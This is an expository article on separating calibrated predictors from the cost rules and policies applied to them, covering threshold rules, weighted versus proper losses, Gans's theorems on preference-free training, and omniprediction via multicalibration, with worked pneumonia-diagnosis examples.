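# Separating predictive models from the policies and preferences applied to them

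## What is separated from what

In the design of AI systems, separation means training a model to predict as accurately as it can, regardless of how the predictions will be used, and applying costs, rules and preferences afterwards. The alternative is to embed the preferences by writing them into the training objective, so that they become part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a hospital can use software that outputs each patient's probability of pneumonia and set its own rule for whom to treat, or it can use software that its makers trained to err toward raising the alarm. Similarly, a company can leave its chatbot as it is and filter the output, or it can tune the chatbot toward the answers the company wants.

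A separated system has two parts. The *predictor* is a model that outputs probabilities of outcomes. The *policy layer* is the replaceable part that turns those probabilities into an action. It holds whatever the operator may later want to change, such as how much weight a mistake gets or a written rule about what is allowed or should be done. This separation is standard practice for ordinary classifiers. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a chapter in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem, such as estimating the chance of rain tomorrow, and a decision problem, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella.

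### Probabilities that can carry a decision

The split only works if the predictor is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the patients to whom it gives 7%, about 7 in 100 turn out to have the disease. But a calibrated predictor can still be useless. One that gives every patient the hospital's average rate, for example, doesn't distinguish between patients. A decision-maker also needs the probabilities to be high for most sick patients and low for most healthy ones.

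Engineers pursue both by choosing a loss function, the formula that scores each prediction against what happened. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. A *proper scoring rule* is a loss that is lowest, on average, when the model outputs exactly the probability its evidence supports. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and call a rule strictly proper when no other forecast does equally well. The idea grew out of the assessment of human forecasters. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians developed it into a general method during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

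The most common example is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. For a patient whose true chance of disease is 7%, an output of 7% has an expected log loss of about 0.25, while outputs of 1% and 20% have expected losses of about 0.33 and 0.32. The absolute gap between output and outcome is not a proper loss. For any patient whose chance is below one half, an output of zero minimises the expected gap, so a model trained on it would drift toward giving this patient 0%.

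In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) calls training with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, "preference-free". It is preference-free in the sense that log loss does not account for how much harm a missed case does or who is harmed.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose a doctor must choose between treating a patient and sending the patient home. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, or false positive, and costs c_FP. Sending a sick patient home is a miss, or false negative, and costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c_FP, because the treatment is wasted only if the patient is healthy. Not treating has an expected cost of q · c_FN. Treating is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

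(1 − q) · c_FP ≤ q · c_FN,

and collecting the terms in q gives the threshold rule:

act when q ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price in money on a missed pneumonia. It is enough to judge how many false alarms one miss is worth. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, use a ratio of 99 to 1 for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Here is the patient with a 7% chance of disease under that ratio and two milder ones, counting a false alarm as one unit of cost:

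| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.93 | 6.93 | Treat |
| 19 | 5% | 0.93 | 1.33 | Treat |
| 9 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.63 | Do not treat |

Cutting the assumed harm of a miss from 99 to 19 doesn't change the decision for this patient, which flips only in the last row. The predictor's output is 7% in every row, and the hospital changes only one number in the policy layer.

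In the first two rows the doctor treats someone who is 93% likely to be healthy. This would be a mistake for a system built to maximise accuracy, but it can be right to act as if one outcome were true when another is more probable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes this idea central to the subject, and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment which is most likely legitimate.

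The card example also shows that a policy layer can contain more than one fixed number. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Because correct decisions also have values here, each cost in the formula becomes the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. It can use the same fraud predictor for both payments and for every amount in between.

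### The same decisions from a weighted loss

The simplest way to embed such preferences is a *class-weighted loss*, which counts errors on some outcomes more heavily than errors on others. In the weighted log loss, a sick patient contributes −w₁ · log p, where p is the model's output, and a healthy patient contributes −w₀ · log(1 − p). Setting w₁ to 99 and w₀ to 1 makes errors on the sick count 99 times as much. This loss is no longer proper. For a patient whose true chance is q, the output that minimises it is

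s(q) = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)),

which is an inflated score and no longer the probability of disease. With weights of 99 to 1, the 7% patient gets a score of 88%. With 19 to 1 the score is 59%, and with 9 to 1 it is 40%. Engineers who train this way usually then apply the default cutoff of 0.5, on the theory that the weights already hold the preference. The hospital would treat in the first two cases and not in the third, exactly as in the table.

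The score s(q) is at least one half when w₁q ≥ w₀(1 − q), or equivalently when q ≥ w₀ / (w₀ + w₁). If the weights have the same ratio as the costs, this is the threshold formula again. Gans uses this as the frictionless benchmark, in which learning is perfect and an unweighted loss with the right threshold leads to the same action for every patient as a weighted loss with a cutoff of 0.5.

If the model learned perfectly, the effect of the weights could even be reversed. Autor and colleagues do this by dividing the score for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling the results to sum to one, which turns the 88% back into 7%. A hospital with a 9-to-1 ratio could therefore use a model trained at 99 to 1 if it knew the weights and raised the cutoff from 50% to about 92%. But it would then be applying its preferences after training, so it would gain nothing from the weights.

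The dispute between the two designs is about what happens when learning is imperfect and when objectives change. Real models learn from finite data, with limited capacity and with regularisation (penalties that keep a model from fitting noise). Under those limits, the loss affects which distinctions the model learns, as well as how it reports them. Suppose one group of patients has a 2% chance of disease, an equally large group has a 12% chance, and a model gives both groups the same score, equivalent to 7%. A hospital with a 10% threshold should treat the second group, but with this model it treats nobody. If it lowers the threshold enough to treat the second group, it will treat the first group too.

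### What changes, and where the system absorbs it

Gans lists the main reasons objectives vary: regulation evolves, organisations revise their safety policies, and users have different needs. A developer who embeds regulation or safety policies in a model must retrain or correct it at each revision. Differences between users are a problem even if nothing changes. For example, two hospitals with ratios of 19 and 9 need opposite decisions about the same patient with a 7% risk, and a model with a single embedded ratio and a fixed cutoff cannot give them both.

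Separation takes three main forms in practice, and they differ in what sort of change they can absorb.

The simplest separation is between a score and a threshold, as in the hospital example. It adapts well to changes in how harmful each error is. Many systems built on language models include a score and threshold of this kind. Gans describes a scoring model that estimates the probability that a draft answer is acceptable, and a policy layer that then decides whether to show the answer, refuse, try again or pass the case to a human reviewer. A company that wants more caution raises the minimum probability an answer must reach.

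Another form leaves a *generator*, a model that produces text, unchanged and adds a selection step. The generator produces several candidate answers, a separate model scores them, and the policy layer picks the one with the best score. Engineers call this best-of-n selection. In a finer-grained version, *decoding-time alignment*, the scoring or mixing happens while the generator is still writing. Replacing the scorer, or changing how it weighs brevity against thoroughness, changes what users see without changing the generator. Selection takes more computing time, since the system may write a dozen answers to deliver one, and the chosen answer can never be better than the best candidate the generator produced.

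The third form is a model with a *policy-reading guard*. A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a prompt, an output or an agent's action breaks a policy. A policy-reading guard receives the text of the policy as input each time it runs, whereas many other guards learn one fixed policy in training.

This last form addresses a weakness in the first. In the scoring setup that Gans describes, the model predicts whether an answer is acceptable *under the current policy*. Changing the threshold can make the system stricter about the same offence, but it can't change what counts as an offence. If a company that used to allow questions about drug doses decides to forbid them, the old score measures the wrong thing, and no cutoff on it will separate dose questions from the rest. The training labels contained the old definition, so part of the policy was in the model's weights, even though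 the system looked fully separated. Giving the guard the written policy at run time moves the definition out of the weights, to the extent that the guard follows that text.

The best-known method for embedding preferences in a generator is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then tune the generator toward answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original generator. The tuned generator needs no selection step, which saves computing on every request. But tuning builds one balance of helpfulness, harmlessness and style into the weights, so an operator who wants a different balance has to tune again or correct the output afterwards. The designs can also be combined, for example by running an RLHF-tuned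 generator behind a guard that applies a written policy.

### Where the idea comes from

The advice to train a model on the data as given, then compute the best decision from its probabilities, is about 25 years old. When Elkan recommended this, engineers who considered some errors worse than others mostly rebalanced the training set, duplicating or discarding examples until the classifier made the trade-off they wanted. Elkan proved the correct formula for rebalancing. For example, to get a 1% threshold from a method that cuts at 50%, one keeps one healthy patient in 99. But Elkan also argued that rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. The stronger criticism that rebalancing could do harm came later.

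In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, the economists Granger and Machina (2006) started from the person who uses a forecast and showed how that person's decision problem generates its own loss function for judging forecasts. They also showed that the usual squared-error loss fits only a narrow and not very realistic set of preferences. Applied to training, this reasoning favours embedding the user's preferences in the model by training it on the loss that the decision defines. Gans accepts the reasoning for forecasts that already exist, because changing the loss function changes how they rank but not what they predict. In machine learning, however, the forecasts themselves depend on the loss used to train the model.

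Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) supplied the economic vocabulary in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Prediction fills in missing information about the state of the world, and judgment is finding out what each action would be worth in each state. In one of their examples, a scan gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Judgment is deciding what a biopsy is worth in either case, and they leave open whether the radiologist is the right person to do it. They assume that judgment takes time and effort and that only people can exercise it. Reward models have blurred the line between prediction and judgment because they are built to predict what people would judge better, but someone still has to decide, for example, that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms rather than 9.

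Autor and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2025 by distinguishing two tasks that a loss function governs at once: choosing how to classify a case given what the model has learned, and learning to tell cases apart. A weight of 99 to 1 leads to the right choices, but it also pushes the best score close to 100% for all but the lowest-risk patients. Over most of the range, a more precise estimate of a patient's risk therefore barely lowers the loss, which weakens the training signal for learning to tell patients apart.

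## Theorems on when to learn first and apply preferences later

Autor and colleagues make their argument for one fixed preference at a time. In January 2026, Gans sought a stronger result, namely conditions under which a model trained without preferences is at least as good for every decision later based on it. The proofs take only a few lines each, but one of the assumptions fails for class weights on the scales that engineers commonly use.

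### A predictor as a spread of beliefs

Suppose 30% of the patients who get an X-ray at a hospital have pneumonia. A predictor sorts the patients into groups by score, and some fraction of each group has pneumonia. Gans describes a predictor entirely by these fractions and the share of patients in each group. A group's fraction is the belief, q, that a rational user should hold after seeing that group's score, even if the score itself is a different number. The comparison between predictors therefore depends only on what each model has learned, not on how a loss distorts its scores.

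The average belief over all patients must equal the base rate of 30%, so predictors differ only in how the beliefs spread around it. A useless predictor puts everyone at 30%, and a perfect one puts 30% of the patients at 100% and the rest at 0%. If blurring or merging the groups of predictor A produces predictor B, then B's beliefs are a *mean-preserving contraction* of A's, with the same average but less spread out. The *convex order* ranks A above B in exactly this case. Formally, the average of φ(q) must be at least as high under A as under B for every convex function φ, meaning every function that curves upward or stays straight.

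The expected payoff of any single action, such as treating, is a straight line in q. If a doctor picks the best action at each belief, the expected payoff at each q is the highest of these lines, so it is a convex function of q. A predictor that ranks higher in the convex order therefore gives at least as high an expected payoff, whatever the actions and payoffs. This is the two-outcome case of a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s.

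### Training as a trade-off

The *Bayes risk* of a loss, H(q), is the lowest expected loss a report can achieve when the belief is q. For log loss it is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Because this curve bends downward, spreading beliefs out around the same mean lowers the average Bayes risk. The more sharply the curve bends at a given predicted risk, the more the loss falls when the model learns to split patients with that prediction into higher-risk and lower-risk groups.

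With nothing to hold it back, training would push on to perfect prediction. Gans adds a learning cost, C, which stands for regularisation, limited capacity, limited data and early stopping, and assumes that training ends at the beliefs Q that minimise

(average of H(q) over Q) + C(Q).

One candidate for C is mutual information, the amount by which the predictor reduces uncertainty about the outcome, multiplied by a price per bit.

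*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) tested whether real networks behave as if they faced such a learning cost, even though no engineer writes it into the code as a single term. The test used a pneumonia detector and 112,120 chest X-rays. Caplin and colleagues trained three versions of the detector, putting 70%, 90% and 99% of the weight on sick patients, then scored each version's predictions, after the best possible rescaling, under all three weighted losses. If training picked the best option from a fixed menu, each loss would be lowest for the version trained on it. They rejected that model (p = 0.0014) because all three losses were lowest for the version trained with the 70% weight. They could not reject the model with a learning cost.

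This is weak support. The gaps were tiny (under the 99% loss, 0.01365 for the mildest weights against 0.01370 for the version trained on that loss), and only 53% of the resampled data sets satisfied the learning-cost condition exactly. Still, the test was not trivial to pass, since any other assignment of the three versions to the three losses would have failed.

### The two theorems

Let t measure how far the training loss embeds preferences, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and let H₀ and H₁ be the Bayes risks at t = 0 and t = 1. Gans needs two substantive assumptions.

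*Diminishing value of information* means that embedding makes the Bayes risk less concave at every belief, or equivalently that H₁ − H₀ is convex. A given widening of the beliefs then reduces loss less under the embedded objective than under the preference-free one.

*Comparability* means that the convex order can rank the beliefs produced by the two kinds of training. Many pairs of predictors can't be ranked, because each is better than the other for some decisions.

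Theorem 1 is that, under these assumptions, embedding preferences contracts the learned beliefs toward the base rate. Call the beliefs from preference-free training Q₀ and those from embedded training Q₁. Each is optimal for its own objective, so Q₀ does at least as well as Q₁ on the first objective and Q₁ does at least as well as Q₀ on the second. Adding the two inequalities makes the learning costs cancel, since each appears once on both sides. What remains is

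average of (H₁ − H₀) over Q₁ ≤ average of (H₁ − H₀) over Q₀.

If Q₁ were more spread out than Q₀, diminishing value would imply the opposite strict inequality. Since the two are comparable, Q₁ must be a contraction of Q₀ or equal to it. The proof doesn't use the natural assumption that more informative beliefs are harder to learn.

Theorem 2 follows because Q₀ ranks above Q₁ in the convex order, and a higher-ranked predictor gives at least as high a payoff in every expected-utility decision. Separation therefore does at least as well for users the developer has never met, for thresholds nobody has set yet, and even for the hospital whose own preferences went into the embedded loss.

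The theorem covers "every decision" only if the outcome stays the same, so it doesn't help when a company changes what counts as an unacceptable answer. The user also has to apply the right threshold without effort, a condition Gans drops in a separate theorem about the effort that attention requires.

The ranking may also fail for users who know something the predictor's score doesn't tell them. Suppose one predictor gets most of its spread from the patients' ages, which the doctor can see anyway, while a second has less spread but gets it from details of the X-ray. The second may be more useful to this doctor. Gans notes that the ranking would then have to hold separately for each thing the doctor might already know.

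### A worked example

Gans includes a case simple enough to solve by hand. The Bayes risk is

H_t(q) = q(1 − q) + t·q²,

and the learning cost is (λ/2)·v², where v is the variance of the beliefs and λ sets how expensive learning is. The number t here is a stylised dial that flattens the curve. It doesn't correspond to any particular ratio of costs.

Since the average belief is fixed at the base rate μ, only the variance v affects the objective. Apart from a constant, training minimises −(1 − t)v + (λ/2)v², which gives v = (1 − t)/λ, as long as that doesn't exceed the variance of a perfect predictor. Many predictors have this variance, and Gans picks the one that assigns some patients 0% and all the others a single high belief of (μ² + v)/μ.

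When μ = 0.3 and λ = 10, the variance at t = 0 is 0.1 and the high belief is 0.633. The predictor clears 53% of patients completely and flags the other 47%. At t = 0.5, the variance is 0.05, the high belief is 0.467, and the predictor flags 64% of patients. At t = 1, learning does not reduce the loss, and the predictor assigns every patient a probability of 30%.

If a miss and a false alarm each cost 1, the threshold is 50%. With the first predictor, the hospital treats the flagged 47%, of whom 37% are healthy, for an expected loss of about 0.174 per patient. With the second, even the flagged patients fall short of 50%. The hospital treats nobody and misses every case, at a loss of 0.300, and it might as well have no predictor. Other costs give other gaps (a false alarm costs 1 throughout):

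| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Loss at t = 0 | Loss at t = 0.5 | Loss at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.174 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.174 | 0.343 | 0.450 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.174 | 0.343 | 0.700 |

The preference-free predictor never does worse than the other two. In the top row, false alarms are penalized so heavily that the hospital treats no one whichever predictor it uses, so all three have the same loss. In the lower rows, the hospital acts on the second predictor's flags, but the flagged group includes so many healthy patients that the loss is about twice as high as it needs to be. No choice of threshold can fix this, because the second predictor groups healthy patients with sick ones.

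### Do class weights satisfy the condition?

Gans chose the dial t so that the value of information would diminish. For real class weights one has to check. Let w₁ be the weight on sick patients and w₀ the weight on healthy ones. Weighting multiplies the curvature of the log loss's Bayes risk at each belief by

ρ(q) = w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + q·w₁).

Where ρ is below 1, the weighted loss gives a weaker incentive to learn than the plain log loss does. As q goes from 0 to 1, ρ moves steadily from w₁ to w₀. It therefore stays at or below 1 everywhere only if neither weight exceeds 1. Here is ρ for a ratio of 99 to 1 on three different scales:

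| Weights on sick and healthy | ρ at q = 0.5% | ρ at q = 7% | ρ at q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 1 | 66 | 12.6 | 1.98 |
| 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 0.0101 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

All three rows express the same preference and lead to the same decisions if learning is perfect, but the theorem applies only to the last row. In the first row, the incentive to learn is higher at every belief below 100%, so the argument of Theorem 1 applies in reverse and weighted training should produce the more informative predictor.

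In the middle row, where the weights average 1, the incentive falls for beliefs above 1% and rises for beliefs below it. The change happens at 1% because, whenever the two weights average 1, ρ equals 1 exactly at the decision threshold w₀/(w₀ + w₁). Autor and colleagues also noticed the rise at extreme probabilities, and they allow that weighted training could be better where initial learning is very easy.

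Shifting learning effort toward very low risks isn't obviously bad for a hospital that will always use a 1% threshold, because its decisions depend on telling a 0.5% patient from a 2% patient, not a 20% patient from a 60% one. The harm is clearer if the hospital later moves to a threshold of 10% or 30%, because the weighted loss barely rewarded accuracy around those risks.

Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proved that a change to someone's decision problem makes information worth more to them, for every starting belief and every source of information, if and only if the new value function minus the old one is convex. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) traces this equivalence back to 1984. Whitmeyer also proved that when the difference isn't convex, there is a starting belief and a learning cost for which the learner expected to be keener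 learns nothing and the other learns something. In the middle row, this means that the weighted model learns more for some base rate and some learning cost. No condition weaker than diminishing value can therefore give the same guarantee, and ordinary class weights don't meet that condition.

Gans offers Theorem 1 as an explanation for Autor and colleagues' experimental finding that weighting after training beat weighting during it, but the theorem's condition fails in those experiments whenever the weights differ. Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that a model giving everyone the base rate would have the same expected loss with and without weighting. This makes a certain weighted average of the weights equal 1, so if the weights differ, one must exceed 1.

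The failure may be small. The base rate of pneumonia in the data that Caplin and colleagues used was 1.27%. In a two-outcome problem with that base rate and a 99-to-1 ratio, this scaling gives weights of about 1.22 and 0.012, and the incentive to learn rises only for beliefs below about 0.2%. The mechanism that Gans describes could well operate over the rest of the range, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

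### Why the scale of the loss matters

Multiplying both weights by the same number can reverse the result, even though it changes neither the best report at a given belief nor the decision that follows. The reversal is possible because the multiplication changes the size of the loss relative to the learning cost, and training trades one off against the other.

In the worked example, doubling the embedded loss at t = 0.5 while leaving the learning cost unchanged raises the variance of the beliefs from 0.05 to 0.1 and produces the same predictor as preference-free training. Tripling the loss raises the high belief to 0.8 and lowers the expected loss at the 50% threshold to 0.075, well below the 0.174 of the preference-free predictor at its original scale. Whitmeyer shows more generally that multiplying all payoffs by a constant makes information more valuable exactly when the constant is at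 least 1. Gans therefore states the condition relative to a fixed, normalised loss.

But a hospital's preferences don't determine the scale of the weights. Elkan discussed two old ways of rebalancing a training set. Duplicating each sick patient 99 times amounts to weights of 99 for the sick and 1 for the healthy, while keeping only one healthy patient in 99 amounts, on average, to weights of 1 and 1/99. With the same complexity penalty added to the total loss, these two methods fall at opposite ends of the table. As one would expect, the model learns less when the engineer discards most of the healthy patients.

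Autor and colleagues, by contrast, argue that larger weights can't make up for a weakened incentive, because in practice engineers would offset a larger loss with a smaller learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. If they are right, the scale has little effect and the shape of ρ is what matters. That shape is the same in every row of the table. Relative to the plain log loss, the incentive at the bottom of the risk range is 99 times the incentive at the top. The weights therefore shift learning from high risks to low ones. Whether they also reduce learning overall depends on the scale and on how the engineer tunes the rest of the training.

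The same reasoning applies to the choice between losses that contain no preferences. The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Like log loss, it is strictly proper. Its Bayes risk at belief q is q(1 − q), which has curvature of size 2 at every belief. For log loss the size is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a belief of 50% and about 101 at 1%. Log loss therefore gives a stronger incentive to learn at every belief, especially about rare outcomes. Gans concludes that log loss produces the more informative predictor when the learning cost is the same and the two predictors can be ranked by informativeness.

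This ranking also depends on scale. Tripling the Brier loss makes its incentive the stronger of the two for beliefs between about 21% and 79%, so neither loss then has the stronger incentive for every belief.

### When the convex order cannot rank two predictors

Gans requires every optimal result at one t to be comparable with every optimal result at another. The worked example does not meet this condition, because its training objective depends only on the variance of the beliefs. At t = 0.5, a predictor that puts five-sixths of the patients at 20% and one-sixth at 80% has a variance of 0.05, the same as the predictor Gans picked, so the two are equally good for training.

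Now suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a miss has a loss of 1, which makes the threshold 75%. The preference-free predictor never goes above 63%, so the hospital treats nobody and its average loss is 0.300 per patient. With the embedded model, which predicts 20% or 80%, the hospital treats the high group and its average loss falls to 0.267. Preference-free training has other optimal results that would match or beat the embedded model, but the set-up doesn't guarantee that training will produce one of them.

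With two outcomes, most of this comparability assumption is unnecessary if the learning cost is an average over beliefs, as the mutual-information cost is. Training then has the same mathematical form as persuasion, a problem in economics in which a sender decides how much to reveal to someone else. In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2022) asked when a change in the sender's payoffs leads to more revealing signals. Their result for two outcomes means that diminishing value is enough to guarantee that, for every optimal result of embedded training, preference-free training has an optimal result at least as informative. Ties can still cause problems.

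This does not work with three or more outcomes. Predicted probabilities for two outcomes lie on a line, so they can spread only along that line. Those for three outcomes, such as healthy, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia, fill a triangle. One training objective may mostly reward telling the sick from the healthy, while another mostly rewards telling bacterial from viral cases. The two models' predictions then spread along different lines through the base rate, and neither model is a blurred copy of the other.

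Whitmeyer proved that this is the normal situation. For problems with finitely many actions and at least three outcomes, making information more valuable guarantees more learning only in two trivial cases, when the two objectives value all information equally or when information was worthless under the first one. The proof constructs a learning cost for which the two objectives' best beliefs lie along different bars of a cross. Curello and Sinander found a similar result for senders whose payoff depends only on the average of the receiver's belief. Outside the two-outcome case, they could always find well-behaved payoffs for which the ranking fails.

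Gans extends both theorems to more outcomes by assuming comparability, and calls the extension "mathematically clean but economically sobering". The assumption seems hard to verify for classifiers with many classes, such as those Autor and colleagues used in their experiments. Gans considers it implausible for models that generate text, and analyses RLHF with different tools.

The two-outcome theory can still help when a decision depends on a single probability. For example, if a hospital only needs the combined chance of either type of pneumonia, the theory applies to that sum, even when the full sets of beliefs can't be ranked. It also applies to a scoring model that estimates whether a draft answer is acceptable, because the only outcomes are acceptable and not acceptable.

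### A test on real scores

Nobody can observe the learning cost directly, but Theorem 1 has an observable consequence. If the theorem describes a given training pipeline, the calibrated scores of the embedded model must be a mean-preserving contraction of those of the preference-free model. The scores must be calibrated before they are compared because weighting inflates the raw scores.

Gans proposes testing for contraction by plotting, for both models, the average amount by which calibrated scores exceed each cutoff k between 0 and 1, with scores below k contributing zero. The preference-free model's curve should be at least as high at every cutoff. Systematic crossings would mean that contraction is the wrong description of what happened.

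In the worked example, the preference-free predictor's curve (t = 0) has a height of 0.205 at a cutoff of 20%, compared with 0.171 for the half-embedded predictor that Gans picked. At a cutoff of 50%, the heights are 0.063 and zero. The 20%-and-80% predictor would fail the check because its curve is lower than the preference-free predictor's at 30% (0.083 against 0.158) but higher at 70% (0.017 against zero).

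The height of each curve at k is proportional to what a hospital with threshold k gains by using the predictor instead of never treating anyone. A crossing therefore shows at which thresholds the embedded model is better. Noise is likely to make real crossings hard to detect. If the losses differ by less than half a percent, as they did in the measurements by Caplin and colleagues, it would take a very large test set to tell a real crossing from a chance one.

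## Theorems on one predictor for many loss functions

Gans's theorems compare two predictors, which requires a way to rank them. Computer scientists have worked on the same problem by comparing one predictor with a fixed collection of simpler decision rules. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked whether engineers can train a predictor once and later adapt it to a wide range of loss functions without going back to the data. For example, one estimate of heart disease risk may have to inform decisions about daily aspirin, cardiac catheterisation and treatments that don't exist yet.

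### The definition

Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y. The definition starts from a family of such losses and a *comparison class* of hypotheses. A hypothesis c is a rule that goes straight from a patient's features x to an action, and the class might contain all linear scores or all small decision trees. Each loss also has a *post-processing function*, k_ℓ, which turns a predicted probability into an action. A predictor p is an *omnipredictor* with error δ if, for every loss in the family,

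average of ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(y, c(x)) over the class + δ.

The best hypothesis on the right may be a different one for each loss, while p stays the same.

The usual k_ℓ picks the action that would be best if the predicted probability p were true. Under squared loss, (y − t)², the best action is to report p. Absolute loss, |y − t|, isn't proper. Its expected value is a straight line in t, so the best output is at one end of the range, 1 if p is at least one half and 0 otherwise. A patient with a 7% risk therefore gets an output of 0.07 under squared loss and 0 under absolute loss. Both outputs can be computed from the predicted probability, but nobody can recover the 0.07 from the 0. If the absolute loss weights misses and false alarms differently, k_ℓ becomes the hospital's threshold rule.

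### Why the true probabilities are out of reach

A predictor that output every patient's true probability of being sick would be an omnipredictor with zero error for any losses and any comparison class, because the best action for a patient depends only on that probability. But a hospital sees each patient once and learns only whether that patient was sick, so it has to pool similar patients to estimate the probability, and few patients are similar when there are many features.

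Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, cite a classical bound on estimating probabilities. If risk varies smoothly with k features, the average error of the estimated probabilities can shrink no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of patients. With ten features, halving the error takes about 4,096 times as many patients. They also prove that matching the best possible decisions under every bounded proper loss would require nearly correct probabilities, so the same limit applies. Omniprediction is attainable only because the predictor has to do as well as the comparison class, rather than match the best possible decisions.

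Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a single predictor that works for many loss functions. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two readings, x₁ and x₂, in which the chance of disease is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best rule is to treat when x₁ ≥ x₂ at a 50% threshold, and when 9x₁ ≥ x₂ at a 10% threshold. Both rules are linear, but no single linear score can produce both, because neither moving the cutoff nor recalibrating the score changes the slope of the dividing line.

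### Multicalibration

The model described earlier gives two equally large groups of patients the same score of 7%, although their risks are 2% and 12%. It is calibrated, but at a 10% threshold (a loss of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm) the hospital treats nobody, and the average loss is 0.63 per patient. The rule "treat the second group" has an average loss of only 0.53. If the comparison class contains that rule, the model's error as an omnipredictor is at least 0.10.

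*Multicalibration* rules out this kind of failure. It requires calibration within each of many overlapping subgroups. Among patients with a score of 7%, for example, about 7% of the women must be sick, and so must about 7% of the smokers and about 7% of those over 65. Researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced it in 2018 to protect subgroups whose prediction errors can be hidden by a good overall average. The training algorithm typically finds a subgroup in which the predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and repeats.

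Gopalan and colleagues replaced subgroups with the hypotheses of the comparison class. They required that, among patients with the same prediction, no hypothesis have more than a small covariance, α, with the outcome. They proved that such a predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. If a loss changes by at most B per unit of action, the error is at most 2αB. Finding the predictor requires only a weak learner, a routine that finds a rule somewhat better than chance whenever the class contains a fairly good one.

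### The proof by simulation

In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) give a more intuitive argument. They keep the same patients but replace each real outcome with a random one, in which the patient is sick with the predicted probability. For these simulated outcomes the predictor is exactly right, so acting on it is at least as good as following any hypothesis, whatever the loss.

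*Outcome indistinguishability* means that a chosen set of tests can't tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. Here the tests measure two things, the average loss from acting on the predictor and the average loss of each hypothesis. If neither differs by more than ε between the two worlds, then

real loss of acting on the predictor ≤ its simulated loss + ε ≤ simulated loss of any hypothesis + ε ≤ real loss of that hypothesis + 2ε.

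So the predictor is an omnipredictor with error 2ε. Calibration is enough to pass the test on the predictor's own decisions. The test on the hypotheses requires *multiaccuracy*, which means that predictions are right on average in each relevant subgroup, but not necessarily at each predicted value.

In the two-group example, treating nobody has a loss of 0.63 in both the real and simulated worlds. But the rule "treat the second group" has a loss of 0.53 in the real world and 0.78 in the simulated one, which has too many sick patients in the first group and too few in the second. This gap shows that the model, although calibrated, is not multiaccurate.

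The simulation argument also works for losses that aren't convex, although the predictor then has to pass more tests. For the losses behind linear and logistic regression, the tests are the hypotheses themselves. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues showed that a regression fitted with a common penalty on large coefficients is already multiaccurate. Their algorithm calibrates it while keeping it multiaccurate, by alternating between corrections for calibration and multiaccuracy.

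### What it costs in data and computing

The 2023 method needed an amount of data that grew like 1/ε¹⁰ as the permitted error ε shrank. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, reduced this to about 1/ε², the same rate as for learning to minimise a single loss. They replaced full calibration with *proper calibration*, which requires prediction errors to average out above and below every cutoff, but not at every predicted value. Proper calibration is easier to check because each side of a cutoff pools many patients, and it suffices because every proper loss is a mixture of threshold losses.

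Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that a method that requires full calibration and multiaccuracy can't reach this rate, at least with the standard measure of calibration error. In their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, methods based on those stronger conditions also did worse than methods designed directly for omniprediction. Stronger conditions can give stronger guarantees, though. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, showed that multicalibration is equivalent to a stricter form of omniprediction, in which the loss and the competing hypothesis may change from one predicted value to the next.

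| What the engineer wants to learn | Growth in data as error ε shrinks | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, ten features | at least 1/ε¹² | 4,096 times as much |
| Omnipredictor, 2023 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
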